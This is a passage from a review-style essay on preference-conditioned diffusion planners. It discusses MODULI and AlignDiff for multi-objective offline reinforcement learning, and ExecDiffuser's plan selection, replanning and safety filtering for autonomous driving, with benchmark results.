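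MODULI has the highest hypervolume on all twelve Narrow datasets, including those four. On the expert hopper it reaches 2.04 against 1.98 for MORvS(P), although its results match the requested weights much less closely. Hypervolume is even less sensitive to holes. MORvS(P) scores 5.14 on the expert walker with or without them.

It is less certain how much of this is due to the slider. Yuan and colleagues compared MODULI with and without the slider on nine Narrow datasets. On most of them, the slider raised hypervolume and lowered return deviation, with little effect on sparsity, but they show the comparison only as a chart.

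Another experiment, which reports numerical values, replaces the slider with a mixture of classifier-free guidance for the weights and classifier guidance for the return. On the Narrow expert data, the slider gave a lower deviation on all six tasks, with large differences on the ant (0.25 against 0.85) and the swimmer (0.10 against 1.12). When the data had holes instead of missing ends, the two methods tied on the ant and the half-cheetah, and the mixture was slightly better on the swimmer. The planner may need little help to handle a hole when it has good examples on both sides. The evidence is shaky, though, because a third method has identical hypervolumes and error margins on both kinds of dataset for five of the six tasks, which suggests a copying mistake.

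### More objectives, extreme requests and poor data

Gaps in the preferences covered by the training data become harder to avoid as objectives are added. In steps of 0.01, there are 101 ways to divide the weight between two objectives, 5,151 ways for three and about 4.6 million for five. Yang and colleagues make the same argument for their pretrained planner, which they claim fills gaps and extends the Pareto front better than earlier methods on most D4MORL tasks. They can also fine-tune it on the deleted trajectories, but the training data then includes the missing preferences.

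Under their definition, an outcome matches a preference missing from the training data if it lies between the outcomes for a lower and a higher preference. Read literally, the definition compares whole lists of weights, and one list is lower than another only if none of its entries is higher. Two different lists that both sum to one can never be ordered this way. The sensible reading is that more weight on speed should bring more speed, but this does not specify how much more.

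Extreme preference weights can also make an agent fail to deliver what the user asked for. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) used a game about gathering resources while avoiding danger to test a model that takes preference weights as input. At extreme weights, the agent sometimes became so aggressive that the game ended early. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model learned real trade-offs. But ending the game early may leave the agent with fewer resources, even when the user put all the weight on collecting them.

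Dong and colleagues mixed random motion into AlignDiff's walker data, which lowers the quality of the data without removing any particular preference. AlignDiff's lead over the next-best method, measured by the area score for how well behaviour matched the settings, grew from 0.18 to 0.23 with 20% random trajectories, then shrank to 0.08 with 50%. The offline reinforcement learning method's score fell from 0.455 to 0.323 with 20% and 0.305 with 50%. The imitation network's score hardly changed (0.319, 0.320 and 0.300), but it had not matched the settings well to begin with.

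AlignDiff also performed well with 2,000 comparisons instead of 10,000, and less well with 500, but a script made the comparisons in that test. Human labels are less consistent than a script's, so a planner that learns from them may need more. Neither experiment tested whether the planner could produce a combination of attributes, such as fast walking with a low torso, after it was removed from the training data.

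### From a good plan to a bad drive

A planner that denoises only states needs an inverse dynamics model to infer the actions. The slider can change MODULI's planned states, but the inverse dynamics model was trained on the same incomplete recordings and may not output an action that produces the new movement. Since the agent executes one action and then plans again, Yuan and colleagues weight errors in the next planned state ten times as heavily as errors in later states during training.

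Chance can mislead a planner even when its actions are accurate. Suppose the motorway takes 20 minutes on one day in ten and 60 minutes otherwise, while the back road always takes 30. Every recorded 20-minute trip used the motorway. If a passenger asks for a 20-minute trip, a planner that imitates those records picks the motorway, which takes 56 minutes on average. The plan meets the request only on the one day in ten when the motorway is fast, and the planner can't control when that happens.

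Frequent replanning corrects small errors because each new plan starts from the car's actual position, but it can cause trouble when several good plans exist. If half of the sampled plans pass a parked lorry on the left and half on the right, a car that draws a new plan ten times a second changes sides about five times a second and keeps heading for the lorry, even though each plan is safe on its own.

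Errors in following a plan can matter as much as the choice of plan. For example, the simulated point strayed far from its planned heart-shaped path.

### Choosing the plan to execute

Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ExecDiffuser*, study the step at which a driving planner commits to one of its candidate plans. They copy the state of the simulator, drive each candidate for eight seconds without replanning, and rate the result on the benchmark's usual criteria. If J(τ) is that rating, the gap they measure is

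average of [ max J(τ) over all candidates − J(chosen plan) ]

The car cannot compute this measure on the road because it can drive only one of the plans. The measure captures poor choices between plans but does not account for how far the car strays from the plan it chose.

The first result is that better candidates can lead to a slightly worse drive. With a selector trained by imitation, an improved plan generator raised the average rating of the best candidate from 90.33 to 91.36, but the rating of the chosen plan fell from 89.82 to 89.64. The gap between them grew from 0.51 to 1.72, and the chosen plan's rating fell in all five training runs. With the final generator, the best candidate averaged 92.93 and the imitation selector's choice 90.43. The chosen plan had therefore improved by 0.61 overall, compared with 2.60 for the best candidate.

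ExecDiffuser changes three things:

1. **Candidates.** The generator makes up to eight plans. In training, it learns most from the plans that do well on a cost combining closeness to the recorded human drive with road boundaries, route, predicted collisions, progress and comfort.
2. **Selection.** A filter removes plans that leave the road or are about to cause a collision. A network trained on the same cost ranks the rest.
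3. **Memory.** The generator and the selector both receive the unexecuted part of the previous plan. A gate reduces its influence when that plan no longer looks safe.

Pei and colleagues then compared selectors on the same candidates. The last column gives nuPlan results on Val14, where the other cars react to the planner's car.

| Selector | Picked the best candidate | Gap | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
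| Trained by imitation | 56.4% | 2.50 | 83.29 |
| Fixed cost formula | 68.9% | 1.82 | 84.18 |
| Learned, without memory | 82.4% | 0.84 | 86.14 |
| Learned, with memory | 86.6% | 0.62 | 87.11 |

Memory also reduced switching between plans. Without it, the planner switched in 13.6% of cases. Always favouring the previous plan lowered the rate to 8.8% but nearly doubled the delay in reacting to a hazard, from 0.16 to 0.31 seconds. The gate lowered switching to 7.3% with a delay of 0.18 seconds.

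Replanning did not fully make up for a poor first choice in a test by Pei and colleagues. They made the car follow either the imitation selector's plan or their own selector's plan for up to four seconds, then let the same full planner take over. After four seconds on the imitation selector's plan, the car recovered from a dangerous or delayed state in 75.4% of cases, compared with 85.9% after their own selector's plan. Its rating over the full eight seconds was also 1.90 points lower when it started with the imitation selector's plan, but that figure includes the four seconds spent on the poorer plan. The rating difference was 2.04 points in turns across traffic and 0.39 points when following a straight road.

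For the full driving tests, two other generative planners were retrained under the same conditions. The results for PDM-Closed, which chooses among proposals using a planning-oriented score, are the published ones.

| nuPlan test | Diffusion Planner | FlowDrive | ExecDiffuser | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, recorded traffic | 89.87 | 91.21 | 92.37 | 92.84 |
| Val14, reacting traffic | 82.38 | 85.37 | 87.11 | 92.12 |
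| Test14-hard, recorded traffic | 75.99 | 77.86 | 79.13 | 65.08 |
| Test14-hard, reacting traffic | 69.22 | 73.09 | 74.61 | 75.19 |
| Test14, recorded traffic | 89.19 | 91.02 | 92.16 | 90.05 |
| Test14, reacting traffic | 82.93 | 87.28 | 88.32 | 91.63 |
| Average | 81.60 | 84.31 | 85.62 | 84.49 |

ExecDiffuser beats both retrained planners on every test. Its average is also higher than PDM-Closed's, but only because of the hard scenes with recorded traffic. PDM-Closed does better in four of the six tests, including all three with reactive traffic. On NAVSIM, ExecDiffuser scored 92.6, 1.4 points above the best result it was compared with. It takes 59.5 milliseconds per plan, about 9 more than Diffusion Planner.

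ExecDiffuser has no preference setting. Its training cost weights predicted risk at 1.5 and progress at 0.3 for every passenger. A user who values progress more would need a selector that takes the preference as an input, and the gap would have to use that user's own rating. For AlignDiff, a tester could run every candidate in the simulator, measure its attributes and check how often the chosen plan comes closest to the request.

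### Warnings

MODULI already computes the distance between the requested weights and the closest recorded ones, which could serve as a warning sign. Yuan and colleagues use this distance to set the slider's strength but do not test it as a warning. They could use their data to test whether return deviation grows with the distance and at what distance the system should issue a warning. A short distance would still not guarantee good behaviour, because every recorded trip with similar weights may be a poor one.

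When a preference is a set of attribute levels, its distance from the training data has to account for combinations of levels. Fast trips and trips with a low torso may both be common in the data even though no trip has both. AlignDiff's selection step could help because it measures how far each finished plan is from the request. Suppose the user asks for a speed of 0.9 and a torso height of 0.1, and the best plan in the batch has 0.6 and 0.3. The squared distance is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13, and the system could report the mismatch before the robot moves. This warning would miss any plan that the attribute model misjudges.

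Pei and colleagues tested a warning for unusable plans, not for unusual preferences. When the filter rejects every candidate, the car makes a controlled stop. According to their simulator check, a stop was necessary in 0.76% of planning cycles. The system detected 87.6% of these and missed the rest, which made up 0.09% of all cycles. It stopped unnecessarily in 0.02% of all cycles. At ten plans a second, 0.09% is about one missed cycle every two minutes, although misses probably come in clusters. None of the missed cases ended in a collision, but in 9.3% of them the car came within a second of one.

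The filter also depends on predicting what other road users will do. It wrongly accepted a plan in 2.7% of all tested states and in 5.1% of those at intersections with a blocked view. When Pei and colleagues made the filter more cautious by adding uncertainty to the predictions, wrongly accepted plans fell from 3.5% to 2.7%, but wrongly rejected ones rose from 3.4% to 4.0%. Both error rates would also need to be measured for a warning about unusual preferences, since passengers who get too many false alarms will start to ignore the warnings.
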